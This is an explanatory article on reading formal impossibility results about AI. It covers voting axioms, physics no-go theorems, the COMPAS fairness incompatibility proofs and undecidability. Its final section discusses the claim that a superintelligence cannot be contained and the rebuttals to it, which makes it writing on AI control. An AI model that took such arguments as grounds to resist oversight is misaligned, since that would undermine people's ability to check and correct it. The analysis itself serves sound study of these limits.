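# How to judge formal impossibility results about AI ethics and governance

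## What an impossibility result says and what it leaves open

An impossibility result is a proof that, under stated assumptions, nothing in a given class can meet all of a given set of requirements. Economists and physicists have worked with such proofs for most of a century. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also proved them about artificial intelligence, where the class may consist of AI systems, tests for AI systems, or schemes for dividing responsibility when an AI system causes harm. The best-known examples show that several common fairness criteria cannot all be met when the predicted outcome occurs more often in one group than in another, unless the predictions are perfect. Newer results concern accountability, human oversight and value alignment (the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values).

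When a proof shows that a requirement can't be met, a regulator may wonder whether to withdraw the requirement, an auditor whether to fail a system for missing it, and a designer whether to stop trying to meet it. The answer depends on exactly what the proof establishes, which is often narrower than the paper's title suggests.

### A committee with three requirements

Take a committee that votes yes or no on proposals. The person drafting its rules wants three things:

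- Unanimity: the committee adopts or rejects a proposal only if every member voted that way.
- Decisiveness: every vote ends in adoption or rejection.
- Disagreement: members may vote differently from one another.

No rule can meet all of these requirements. Suppose Ana votes yes and Ben votes no, as the disagreement requirement permits. Decisiveness means the committee must either adopt or reject the proposal. Unanimity fails in both cases, because adopting the proposal overrides Ben's vote and rejecting it overrides Ana's.

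This example is enough to define the logical terms needed for the larger theorems. Each requirement is an axiom, which means it is an assumption of the theorem. The formal model consists of the mathematical objects and definitions that represent the real committee: a list of members, one vote from each, and a rule that turns every possible set of votes into "adopt", "reject" or "no decision". A theorem is a statement that follows from the definitions and axioms by logic alone, and its proof is the series of steps that derives it. Axioms are consistent if at least one object in the model satisfies them all. The impossibility result is only that the committee's three axioms are inconsistent.

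Any two of them are consistent, though. Majority voting with a casting vote for the chair gives up only unanimity, a committee that adjourns whenever it splits gives up only decisiveness, and a committee that seats only people certain to vote alike gives up only disagreement. These examples show that the axioms are independent, meaning that none of them follows from the others. A drafter can therefore drop any one of them without the remaining axioms implying it. Researchers establish independence by constructing, for each axiom, an object that violates it and satisfies the rest. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), which sets out four axioms for dividing responsibility between people and AI agents, has one such construction per axiom.

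### The "if" in front of the theorem

Write M for the formal model, B for the background assumptions, and A1, A2 and A3 for the axioms. The committee theorem then has this form:

If M and B hold, then A1, A2 and A3 do not all hold.

This is logically the same as "if M and B hold, then at least one of A1, A2 and A3 fails", which leaves open which one fails. A drafter who reads the theorem as a proof that committees cannot be unanimous has added the premise that decisiveness and disagreement matter more than unanimity. That premise may be a good one, but the drafter has to argue for it separately.

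Another way to avoid the impossibility is to change the assumptions in the "if" clause. The committee model represents a meeting as a single ballot. If the drafter instead modelled several ballots with discussion in between, as in a jury room, members could disagree on the first ballot and agree on the last, and the committee might satisfy all three requirements as the drafter meant them. Whether it would always decide depends on whether discussion brings members' views closer together, which can't be studied in the one-ballot model because it leaves discussion out.

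The theorem also doesn't show how often the requirements conflict. Suppose three members vote independently, each with a 50 per cent chance of voting yes. They will split on 75 per cent of proposals, so a unanimity rule would leave most proposals undecided. If each votes yes 90 per cent of the time, they split on 27 per cent, and at 99 per cent they split on about 3 per cent. The theorem holds for all three committees, but in the last one a sensible drafter might keep unanimity and accept an occasional adjournment.

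### What physicists learned from their no-go theorems

Physicists call their impossibility results no-go theorems, and they have had longer to learn the uses and limits of such results. In *No-Go Theorems* (2021), the philosopher of physics Radin Dardashti studies this record, taking as the main case a 1960s search for a way to combine two kinds of symmetry. External symmetries concern space and time. For example, the laws of physics are the same here as a mile away. Internal symmetries concern the identity of particles. For example, protons and neutrons are nearly interchangeable under the strong nuclear force.

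Physicists had two reasons for wanting to combine the proton–neutron symmetry with the symmetries of space and time. The first was that unification had worked well in particle physics before. The second was that protons and neutrons have slightly different masses, although their masses would have to be exactly equal if the symmetries were independent. If the symmetries interact in the right way, the equation becomes m_p² = m_n² − c², where c is a constant that experiments can determine.

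Attempts to carry this out failed, and several no-go theorems followed. Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved the most famous one in 1967. It showed that, under five listed conditions, internal and external symmetries can coexist but not mix. Most physicists considered the matter closed. Yet within a few years three separate groups had mixed the two kinds of symmetry in what physicists now call supersymmetry. None of the groups had set out to get round the theorem, and their first papers did not mention it. Coleman and Mandula had described symmetries with Lie algebras, which use the difference AB − BA between performing two operations in one order and in the other. The three groups used a more general structure, graded Lie algebras, which also allow the sum AB + BA and had been known to mathematicians since the mid-1950s. Coleman and Mandula's proof contained no error, but its restriction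 to ordinary Lie algebras was not among the five listed conditions.

Dardashti uses this history to divide no-go theorems into five elements. A no-go theorem shows a contradiction among them, so anyone who accepts the proof has to give up at least one.

| Element | Example from the search for combined symmetries | What rejecting it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A symmetry that mixes internal and external kinds | Ending the search |
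| Physical assumptions | At almost all energies, any two particle waves scatter off each other | Arguing that nature behaves otherwise, or that a weaker assumption is enough |
| Mathematical structure | Lie algebras as the description of symmetry | Looking for a different or more general description |
| Framework | The theory of particle scattering in which Coleman and Mandula worked | Posing the question within another theory, or as pure mathematics |
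| Background assumptions | Measured quantities are real numbers | Reaching the goal at the cost of something well supported elsewhere |

Dardashti argues that the elements of a no-go theorem other than its goal differ widely in how well settled they are. Readers tend to reject the goal because nobody has yet achieved it, while the other elements look like settled science. Experiments support the conservation of energy, but some other assumptions enter a proof only because the derivation needs them. Coleman and Mandula described one of their five conditions as "both technical and ugly". The choice of mathematical structure is the least secure element, since no one can survey every structure that might have served instead. Dardashti therefore advises treating no-go theorems, at first, as "go theorems", which map the routes still worth trying. If every alternative structure has problems of its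 own, the case that the goal is really impossible grows stronger.

The goal needs the same care, because a small change in it can make a theorem irrelevant. Cuffaro (2016), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, argues that some striking theorems about quantum mechanics have no force when the question is what engineers can build rather than what the world is like. A theorem may rule out a certain kind of theory of nature without ruling out a classical machine that reproduces the same statistics. Regulators, like engineers, mostly ask what can be built.

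An impossibility result can stay in dispute for decades because people disagree about a definition. In 1932 John von Neumann argued that no "hidden variables", extra facts that would fix the result of every measurement in advance, could underlie quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann in 1935 and John Bell in 1966 replied that one of his four assumptions, about averages of quantities that cannot be measured together, need not hold for the hidden states. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, counters that this supposed assumption is only a definition and that the proof does exclude a definite class of theories. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, side with Hermann and Bell, while *Hidden Variables* (2024) calls for von Neumann's analysis to be rehabilitated. Bub and his critics agree on what follows from the four assumptions but disagree about what one of them means.

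A physical assumption is true or false, and an experiment may one day settle it, but many axioms in AI ethics are demands. No experiment could confirm that the shares of responsibility for an accident ought to add up to one, so a person who rejects that axiom is making a value judgement and should be ready to defend it. The mathematical structure is still as open to challenge as it was in 1967. Describing responsibility as fractions of a fixed total is already a choice, and a different description might remove the conflict or produce a new one.

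*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis containing sixteen formal results about AI, follows something like Dardashti's advice by treating each result as a design specification. Its model is the use of Arrow's theorem, the 1951 proof that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Economists first read that theorem as bad news and later used it to decide which condition to relax. The thesis claims that every impossibility result becomes constructive when properly interpreted, and accepts that results whose only practical lesson is to avoid the problem would count against this view. Dardashti's version is safer because it allows that some goals may prove out of reach after a proper search.

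### Kinds of result in AI ethics and governance

Papers in this field use the word "impossible" for several different things, and the difference affects what a reader can do about it.

Some impossibility results, like the committee theorem and Arrow's theorem, identify axioms that cannot all hold together. Avoiding the conflict requires dropping or weakening an axiom, or changing the model. In 2018, Peter Eckersley used theorems of this kind to argue that no single objective for an AI system can satisfy all reasonable demands on it (cited in Großmann 2026, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*).

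Other impossibility results rest on statistical identities, which are equations that hold whatever the data. The fairness theorems use an identity that ties a group's error rates to its base rate (the share of the group that has the predicted outcome). When base rates differ between groups, another quantity in the identity usually has to differ too. Nobody can reject the identity, but it leaves open which quantities should be equal and how large a gap is tolerable.

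Undecidability results concern questions that no computer program can answer correctly in every case. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) applies a theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953 and concludes that no tool can determine, for every program, whether it will violate a governance policy. This holds when the programs come from a language that can express any computation, and the policy concerns their behaviour and is more specific than "allow everything" or "deny everything". The result leaves open whether a tool can check particular programs. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), on the blog Computational Complexity, that people do know how most well-designed programs work, despite Rice's theorem. He finds neural networks less reassuring because people can mostly study them only through their inputs and outputs.

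A computational hardness result concerns a task that is possible, but for which every known general method takes far too long on the worst inputs. Großmann cites a 2017 proof that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which places it in a large family of problems for which no one knows a fast general method. Großmann uses this and similar results to argue that alignment is not solvable, but concedes that they describe the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to check. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) has a result of the same type. In its model, people and AI systems exchange messages until they probably agree closely enough about the tasks at hand. They can always reach this agreement, but for agents with limited computing power the amount of communication grows exponentially with the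 number of tasks and the number of agents, so it becomes impractical beyond a certain size.

Hardness results usually also depend on an unproven conjecture. An NP-complete problem has no fast general method only if P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. That question was still open in November 2026, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced another such conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, in 1999. It was the conjecture that every method for solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers derived many further hardness results from it. In October 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the hypothesis is false, and Fortnow describes the consequences in Computational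 Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The derived results remain valid as conditionals, but because their condition is false, they no longer give any reason to think the problems are hard.

In practice almost nothing changed. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of the new algorithm that attains the main bound only tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number is some 39,000 digits long, and no computer could store such an input. Conversely, Fortnow points out in the 2025 post that good software now solves or closely approximates many practical instances of NP-complete problems, though their formal status has not changed. A regulator who wants to know whether a particular check on a particular model is feasible will learn more from trying it than from knowing the problem's complexity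 class.

### The order of the checks

An impossibility result is a conditional, so a reader can examine it piece by piece. The reader saves the most effort by first checking for faults that would make the remaining work pointless.

1. The claim and its proof. Which systems or rules does the theorem cover, what does it assume, and does the conclusion follow?
2. The axioms. Does the person relying on the theorem have to accept each one, and does the conflict survive a relaxation, meaning the replacement of an axiom by a weaker one?
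3. The definitions. Do they shut out an option that nobody listed, as the choice of Lie algebras did in 1967?
4. The size of the conflict. With the actual figures of the case at hand, how far short of the requirements must a system fall, and how often?
5. The simulations. If the paper also reports tests on artificial cases, what do those add to the proof, and how much depends on the way the researchers generated them?
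6. The decision. Which requirement should give way, by how much, and who has the authority to choose?

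## The fairness incompatibility theorems, step by step

The best-known impossibility results about AI came out of an argument over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a risk score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The American company Northpointe, later renamed Equivant, sold it to courts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, many US states and localities use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. COMPAS doesn't take a defendant's race as an input.

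### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of the COMPAS scores that Broward County, Florida, gave to defendants in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's reporters searched public records for new arrests over the following two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated everyone with a score of 5 or more as flagged. The counts below come from its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. "Reoffended" means the police arrested the person again.

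| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 63.0% | 59.1% |

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who were flagged. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who were not flagged. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who reoffended.

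ProPublica called COMPAS biased because its two error rates differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have gone unflagged. Northpointe replied that a flag meant about the same for both groups, since roughly six in ten flagged defendants reoffended in each. Flores and colleagues, who also criticized the article, found that each individual score corresponded to about the same reoffending rate in both groups. ProPublica answered that Northpointe was taking the viewpoint of its customers, mainly judges, and that things looked very different to a defendant wrongly classified as a future criminal.

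*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its two-year dataset. The mistake put the overall reoffending rate at 45.1 per cent, when a corrected figure is 36.2 per cent, so the base rates and predictive values in the table are too high. It has little effect on the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

### The criteria in words and symbols

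Let Y = 1 if a person reoffends and 0 otherwise. Let S be the person's score, from 0 to 1, and let D = 1 if the person is flagged and 0 otherwise. P(...) stands for a proportion and E(...) for an average, each within one group.

| Criterion | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Among people with a score of s, a fraction s reoffend | P(Y = 1 given S = s) = s in every group |
| Balance | Reoffenders have the same average score in every group, and so do non-reoffenders | E(S given Y = 1) and E(S given Y = 0) are each equal across groups |
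| Equal error rates | False positive and false negative rates are the same in every group | P(D = 1 given Y = 0) and P(D = 0 given Y = 1) are each equal across groups |
| Predictive parity | The same fraction of flagged people reoffend in every group | P(Y = 1 given D = 1) is equal across groups |
| Demographic parity | The same fraction of every group gets a flag | P(D = 1) is equal across groups |

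Other writers use these names for different conditions. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, complain that "calibration" and "equalised odds" each refer to several requirements, which leads people to misreport the theorems. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, counts a score as calibrated if people who share it reoffend at the same rate in both groups, whatever that rate is. This definition suits COMPAS because a COMPAS score, such as 7, is not a probability. Replacing each COMPAS score with the reoffending rate that goes with it gives the stricter version.

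Calibration and predictive parity also differ, although accounts of the COMPAS dispute often conflate them. Northpointe's reply concerned predictive parity. A calibrated score can fail it because "flagged" covers everyone who scores from 5 to 10. If the flagged members of one group mostly have 9s and 10s and those of the other mostly have 5s, the first group's flagged members will reoffend more often, even though each score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups.

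### One count of mistakes, two denominators

*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) explains simply how Northpointe and ProPublica could both be right. Both counted false positives, but they divided by different totals. The 805 black defendants who were wrongly flagged made up 37 per cent of all flagged black defendants and 45 per cent of all black defendants who did not reoffend. The 349 white defendants who were wrongly flagged made up 41 per cent of all flagged white defendants and 23 per cent of all white defendants who did not reoffend. A flag was therefore slightly more likely to be wrong for a white defendant, but black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely to be flagged as white defendants who did not reoffend.

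It is easy to define the false positive rate with the wrong denominator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as a share of the people predicted to have the trait. That share is 1 − PPV, so under this definition equal false positive rates would be the same as predictive parity, and the two could never conflict.

Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, use an invented parole example to show the effect of the base rate. Of 1,000 women, 500 fail on parole and 500 succeed. A prediction tool gets 300 of each right and 200 of each wrong, so both error rates are 40 per cent. Its predictions of failure and of success are also each wrong 40 per cent of the time. Among the men, twice as many fail (1,000) and the same number succeed (500). The tool correctly predicts 600 of the failures and misses 400, and its results for the successes are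 the same as for the women. Both error rates are still 40 per cent, but now 200 of the 800 predictions of failure are wrong (25 per cent), and 400 of the 700 predictions of success are wrong (57 per cent).

Berk and colleagues then adjust the tool for men so that it correctly predicts 800 of the 1,000 failures. Predictions of success are now wrong 40 per cent of the time for men, as they are for women. But the men's false negative rate has fallen to 20 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for women.

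### The proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

An example can't rule out every possible adjustment, so a proof is needed. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that calibration and balance can both hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. In their model, each person has a list of features, and the designer of the score knows exactly what fraction of the people with each list will reoffend. The designer may turn features into scores by any rule, including one that is partly random. The result therefore also applies to designers who know less, whether the scores come from software or from a judge.

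The short version of the proof uses only averages. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its non-reoffenders, and y the average score of its reoffenders.

1. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p. If 100 people have a score of 0.3, then 30 of them reoffend, and their scores also add up to 30. The same match holds at every other score, so all the scores in the group add up to the number of reoffenders. Dividing by the number of people gives p.
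2. A fraction 1 − p of the group averages x and a fraction p averages y, so the group's average score is (1 − p)x + py. Together with step 1 this gives (1 − p)x + py = p.
3. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. One pair of numbers must therefore satisfy the equation for both base rates.
4. The equation can be rewritten as x = [p/(1 − p)](1 − y). If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) has two different values, and x can equal both multiples of 1 − y only if 1 − y is zero. Hence y = 1 and x = 0.
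5. No score lies outside the range from 0 to 1. If reoffenders average 1, every one of them has a score of exactly 1, and if non-reoffenders average 0, every one of them has 0. This is perfect prediction.

With base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, for instance, the two equations simplify to x + y = 1 and 3x + 2y = 2. Their only common solution is x = 0 and y = 1.

Step 1 uses calibration only to fix the group's average score, so a weaker requirement might be enough for the proof. Nielsen and Stewart report that Stewart and colleagues proved in 2024 that a requirement called base rate tracking is enough. It allows a group's average score to differ from its base rate, as long as the difference d is the same in every group. The equation becomes (1 − p)x + py = p + d. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives y − x = 1, which only a perfect score satisfies.

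Balance concerns average scores, not the yes-or-no decisions that a court bases on them, so the theorem doesn't rule out having both a calibrated score and decisions based on it that have equal error rates. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites work by Reich and Vijaykumar showing that the two can be compatible. The theorem also covers only outcomes that either happen or don't. For quantities such as income, the same paper identifies conditions under which the conflict persists and others under which it disappears.

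### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova's result does concern yes-or-no decisions. She showed that predictive parity and equal error rates conflict when base rates differ, by means of an equation that holds for any tool and any group:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from counting. A tool flags a fraction 1 − FNR of the reoffenders, and for each reoffender it flags, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people who will not reoffend. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives per reoffender. There are p/(1 − p) reoffenders for every non-reoffender, so multiplying the result by p/(1 − p) gives the number of false positives per non-reoffender, which is the false positive rate.

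These are the COMPAS figures:

| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | Product (FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 0.448 |
| White defendants | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 0.235 |

If COMPAS had met Northpointe's criterion exactly, with a PPV of 59.1 per cent for both black and white defendants, the middle factor would be 0.691 in both rows, but p/(1 − p) would still differ. The two groups could then have equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates, but not both. If black defendants had the white false negative rate of 47.7 per cent, their false positive rate would be 38 per cent, against 23.5 per cent for white defendants. If they had the white false positive rate instead, their false negative rate would be 68 per cent.

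Whether the group with the higher base rate also has the higher false positive rate depends on how the scores are distributed, although Long presents this pattern as a general consequence of calibration. For example, one group of 100 people might all have a calibrated score of 0.5, so that 50 of them reoffend. In a second group of 100, 20 people might have a calibrated score of 0.9 and 80 a score of 0.1, so that 26 reoffend. If the court flags everyone above 0.6, it flags nobody in the first group, whose false positive rate is zero. In the second group it flags 20 people, two of whom will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 2 out of 74, or 2.7 per cent. The second group has the higher false positive rate despite its lower base rate. Long's pattern does hold for COMPAS, and it is common where one group's scores are shifted upwards.

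Some critics of ProPublica thought its threshold was too low and that only scores above 7 should count as high risk. Chouldechova found that both error rates were still clearly unequal at that threshold.

### The exceptions

If two groups have the same base rate, a designer can meet calibration and balance by giving everybody that base rate as a score, but such a score is useless for telling people apart. More informative scores may also meet both criteria, but equal base rates don't guarantee that any given score will. The other exception is perfect prediction, and tools like COMPAS are far from it. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS ranked a randomly chosen pair of defendants correctly about 64 per cent of the time.

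Chouldechova's identity allows a further case in which predictive parity and equal error rates hold together. When PPV is 1, the middle factor is zero, so the false positive rate is also zero, whatever the base rate. A tool that never flags anyone wrongly, but misses 30 per cent of the reoffenders in each group, therefore satisfies both criteria without being perfect. Unflagged members of the group with the higher base rate are still more likely to reoffend than unflagged members of the other group. Nielsen and Stewart mention a stranger case, a tool that is wrong about everybody. It flags every non-reoffender and no reoffender, so its PPV is 0 and its error rates are 100 per cent in every group.

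Base rates may also change in response to the tool. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who adjust their behaviour to the decision rule, and shows that a designer can then achieve both predictive parity and equal error rates, even for groups that start from different circumstances. Chouldechova's identity still applies to the resulting behaviour, so a tool that flags some people correctly and others mistakenly can satisfy both criteria only if people's responses make the base rates equal. The theorems take base rates as given, which is reasonable for an audit of past decisions but less so for a policy meant to change behaviour.

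### Earlier conflicts and Miconi's generalisation

Researchers on educational and employment tests had found much the same conflict almost fifty years earlier. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces this work to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which led people to ask whether college and job tests were discriminatory. In the 1960s the psychologist T. Anne Cleary defined a test as biased against a group if it consistently predicted worse results than the group's members achieved, and biased in their favour if it consistently predicted better ones. In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed instead that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in every group.

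In the same year Richard Darlington restated both definitions as correlations and proved them incompatible. Suppose later performance has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with test score. Cleary's definition requires a correlation of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 between group and test score, whereas Thorndike's requires 0.2. The two agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly or if performance is unrelated to group, the same two exceptions Kleinberg and colleagues found in 2016. Hutchinson and Mitchell add that Darlington's translation of Cleary's definition seems to hold only when the variables follow a multivariate normal distribution (the bell curve extended to several variables), a condition Darlington did not state. By 1976 other testing researchers had also defined predictive parity and equal error rates.

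Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, brought Thorndike's ratio into the modern dispute. Miconi sorts the usual measures into three sets:

- how often people with each outcome get a flag (the error rates);
- how often people with and without a flag have the outcome (the predictive values);
- the number of flags divided by the number of actual cases, which Miconi calls "calibration" in yet another sense of the word.

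When base rates differ, a tool that equalises one of these sets across groups must have some inequality in each of the others. COMPAS also has some inequality in the third set. Among all black defendants, it flagged 58.8 per cent and 51.4 per cent reoffended, which is 1.14 flags per reoffender. Among all white defendants, it flagged 34.8 per cent and 39.4 per cent reoffended, which is 0.88 flags per reoffender.

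Miconi's summary lists only two exceptions, perfect predictors and trivial ones that flag everyone or no one. His proof also assumes that the tool makes both kinds of mistake. This assumption is necessary, because the tool described above, which never flags wrongly and misses 30 per cent of reoffenders, has equal error rates and the same number of flags per reoffender (0.7) in both groups. Miconi also points out that a designer can equalise single measures from different sets. PPV, flags per reoffender and false negative rates can all be equal across groups at once, but the false positive rates then differ.

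### Counterfactual fairness

All the criteria so far compare statistics between groups, but counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva proposed in 2017, concerns the individual. *Bias, Fairness, and Accountability with AI and ML Algorithms* (2021) gives the example of a decision that is fair if it would have been the same regardless of the person's gender. Testing this requires a causal model, because a person of another gender or race might also have had a different school, job or arrest record.

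Fabian Beigang's 2023 theorem, which Nielsen and Stewart list with the other impossibility results, adds counterfactual fairness to the criteria in conflict. Such a conflict can arise when a tool achieves counterfactual fairness by using only facts about a person that group membership does not influence, and these facts are distributed alike in both groups. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) proves that counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity under conditions of this kind. Both groups then have the same average score and the same share of flags.

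If the base rates differ, this rules out calibration, because each group's calibrated scores average to its base rate p. It also rules out equal error rates for any informative tool. The tool flags a share p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR of each group. If the error rates are equal but the base rates differ, these shares can match only if 1 − FNR = FPR, which means the tool flags reoffenders and non-reoffenders at the same rate.

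The argument depends on its causal assumptions. *Causal Context* also describes some causal structures in which counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equal error rates, and others in which it corresponds to calibration. Anyone who cites a theorem about counterfactual fairness therefore has to defend a claim about how group membership affects people's lives, something the older theorems don't require.

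### The Pokémon theorem

Each of these theorems concerns a particular list of criteria. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves a more general result: as long as the two groups' data differ, a tool that satisfies any finite list of criteria violates some other criterion. A regulator therefore cannot certify a tool as fair by finding a better finite checklist.

The proof is geometric, and a small example conveys the idea. Suppose the only information on file about each person is their number of previous convictions, which is 0, 1 or 2.

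| Previous convictions | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 40% | −10 |
| 1 | 40% | 20% | +20 |
| 2 | 30% | 40% | −10 |

We can draw the three numbers in the last column, (−10, 20, −10), as an arrow in three-dimensional space. A fairness criterion is also an arrow, because it assigns a number to each kind of person and requires the average of that number to be the same in both groups. If the risk score is the number of previous convictions, then "equal average scores" is the arrow (0, 1, 2). To check whether the criterion is satisfied, we multiply the two arrows entry by entry and add up the results: 0 × (−10) + 1 × 20 + 2 × (−10) = 0. It is satisfied, since both groups average one conviction. A result of zero also means that the two arrows are at right angles.

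If a tool satisfies every criterion on a checklist, its difference arrow is at right angles to all of them. Unless the groups' data are identical, the arrow has some length, so it can't be at right angles to itself. The tool therefore violates the criterion that points in the same direction as the arrow, which wasn't on the checklist. Here that criterion is (−1, 2, −1), and the check gives 10 + 40 + 10 = 60 rather than zero. More natural criteria fail too. For example, a rule that flags anyone with at least one conviction flags 70 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B.

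With only three kinds of people, two well-chosen criteria would be enough to show that the groups' data are identical. Real data may include age, income and many other continuous quantities. Matsui Smola and Smola therefore use a mathematical tool called a kernel to represent each group's data as a point in a space that can have infinitely many dimensions. They choose the kernel so that two groups share a point only if their data are identical. The argument about right angles also works in this space, and a finite checklist can cover only finitely many of the directions in which groups may differ. The same argument, with the corresponding data, covers criteria that apply only to people with the same outcome, such as equal error rates.

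Unlike the theorems of 2016 and 2017, this one holds even when base rates are equal. It is also a different kind of result. The older theorems show that certain criteria exclude one another, while the Pokémon theorem shows that satisfying any number of them is insufficient. Matsui Smola and Smola connect the two by considering infinite checklists, which can certify one of three properties of a score:

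- independence: the scores are distributed alike in both groups;
- separation: they are distributed alike among reoffenders, and also among non-reoffenders;
- sufficiency: people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups.

When base rates differ between groups, any two of independence, separation and sufficiency conflict. A score can satisfy independence and separation only if it carries no information about the outcome, and separation and sufficiency only if it predicts the outcome perfectly. No score can satisfy both independence and sufficiency. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows from the same reasoning.

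How much the Pokémon theorem matters depends on its definition of unfairness. Matsui Smola and Smola call the distance between the two groups' data "residual unfairness", so every difference between the groups counts as potential unfairness, even if nobody objects to it. If the data included shoe size, a difference in average shoe size between men and women would violate a criterion. The theorem guarantees that some criterion is violated, but it may not be one that a court or regulator has reason to care about. Whether a violation matters is also a question for the more familiar criteria. The theorem covers only two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, and it leaves out causal criteria such as counterfactual fairness.

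Matsui Smola and Smola present their result as the reason the debate about fairness criteria has lasted sixty years. Hutchinson and Mitchell's history suggests a more ordinary reason. Testing researchers in the 1970s had only a handful of definitions to choose from, and they gave up because they could not agree on when to prefer one over another. One of them, Robert Linn, wrote in 1976, "Values are implicit in the models."

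## Stating the claim in full and checking the proof

The first check is to rewrite the theorem as "for every system in class S, no procedure does T, given assumption B" and then look for claims in the paper's title or abstract that go beyond that sentence.

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues fits this form. For every pair of groups with different base rates, no risk score is both calibrated and balanced unless perfect prediction is possible. Because the theorem holds for every such pair, a court can apply it directly to the two groups in its own records.

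Many results about controlling AI have the form "no procedure does T for every system in class S." This is weaker than the claim that no procedure does T for any system in S. Each system may still have a procedure that works for it, just as a building without a master key may still have a key for each door.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The best-known results of the master-key kind come from computability theory, the study of what programs can work out. The halting problem is to write a program that can predict whether any given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such predictor exists. If one did, somebody could write a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts, so the prediction would be wrong. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve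 the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare the predictor to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. The catalogue fails when an author decides to do the opposite of what it lists.

Rice's theorem extends this to almost any question about what a program does, such as whether it ever prints the letter X. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no procedure can answer the question correctly for all programs. The theorem does not cover questions about how a program is written, such as whether it is shorter than 100 lines.

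*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to harm. It correctly proves that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether running that program on that input will harm people. For any program and input, we can build a new program that first runs the old one on that input in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when the old one stops, so a procedure that could always tell whether a program does harm would solve the halting problem.

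The title claims more than this, partly because of the word "contained". Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if a control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, "and allows it otherwise". Never letting the machine act would contain it in the ordinary sense, but not under this definition, because that would also block harmless actions.

A superintelligence (a system far more capable than any person) would also be one program rather than all programs. To apply their proof to it, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could simulate any other program and that its language would include a harmful operation. But a program can have both features without doing harm. For example, it might run whatever code it receives, report the result on a screen and never use the harmful operation.

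*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, makes a similar objection. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any computation but chooses which ones to carry out, and engineers could likewise build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary code. The response adds that people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no general procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

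Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this. They reply that formal verification (proving that a program behaves as specified) works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, while a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change would need an unrestricted language and the state of the world as its input. This may be right as a prediction about engineering, and CSER agrees that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice. But it doesn't follow from the theorem, because an unrestricted language also contains many programs that are easy to verify.

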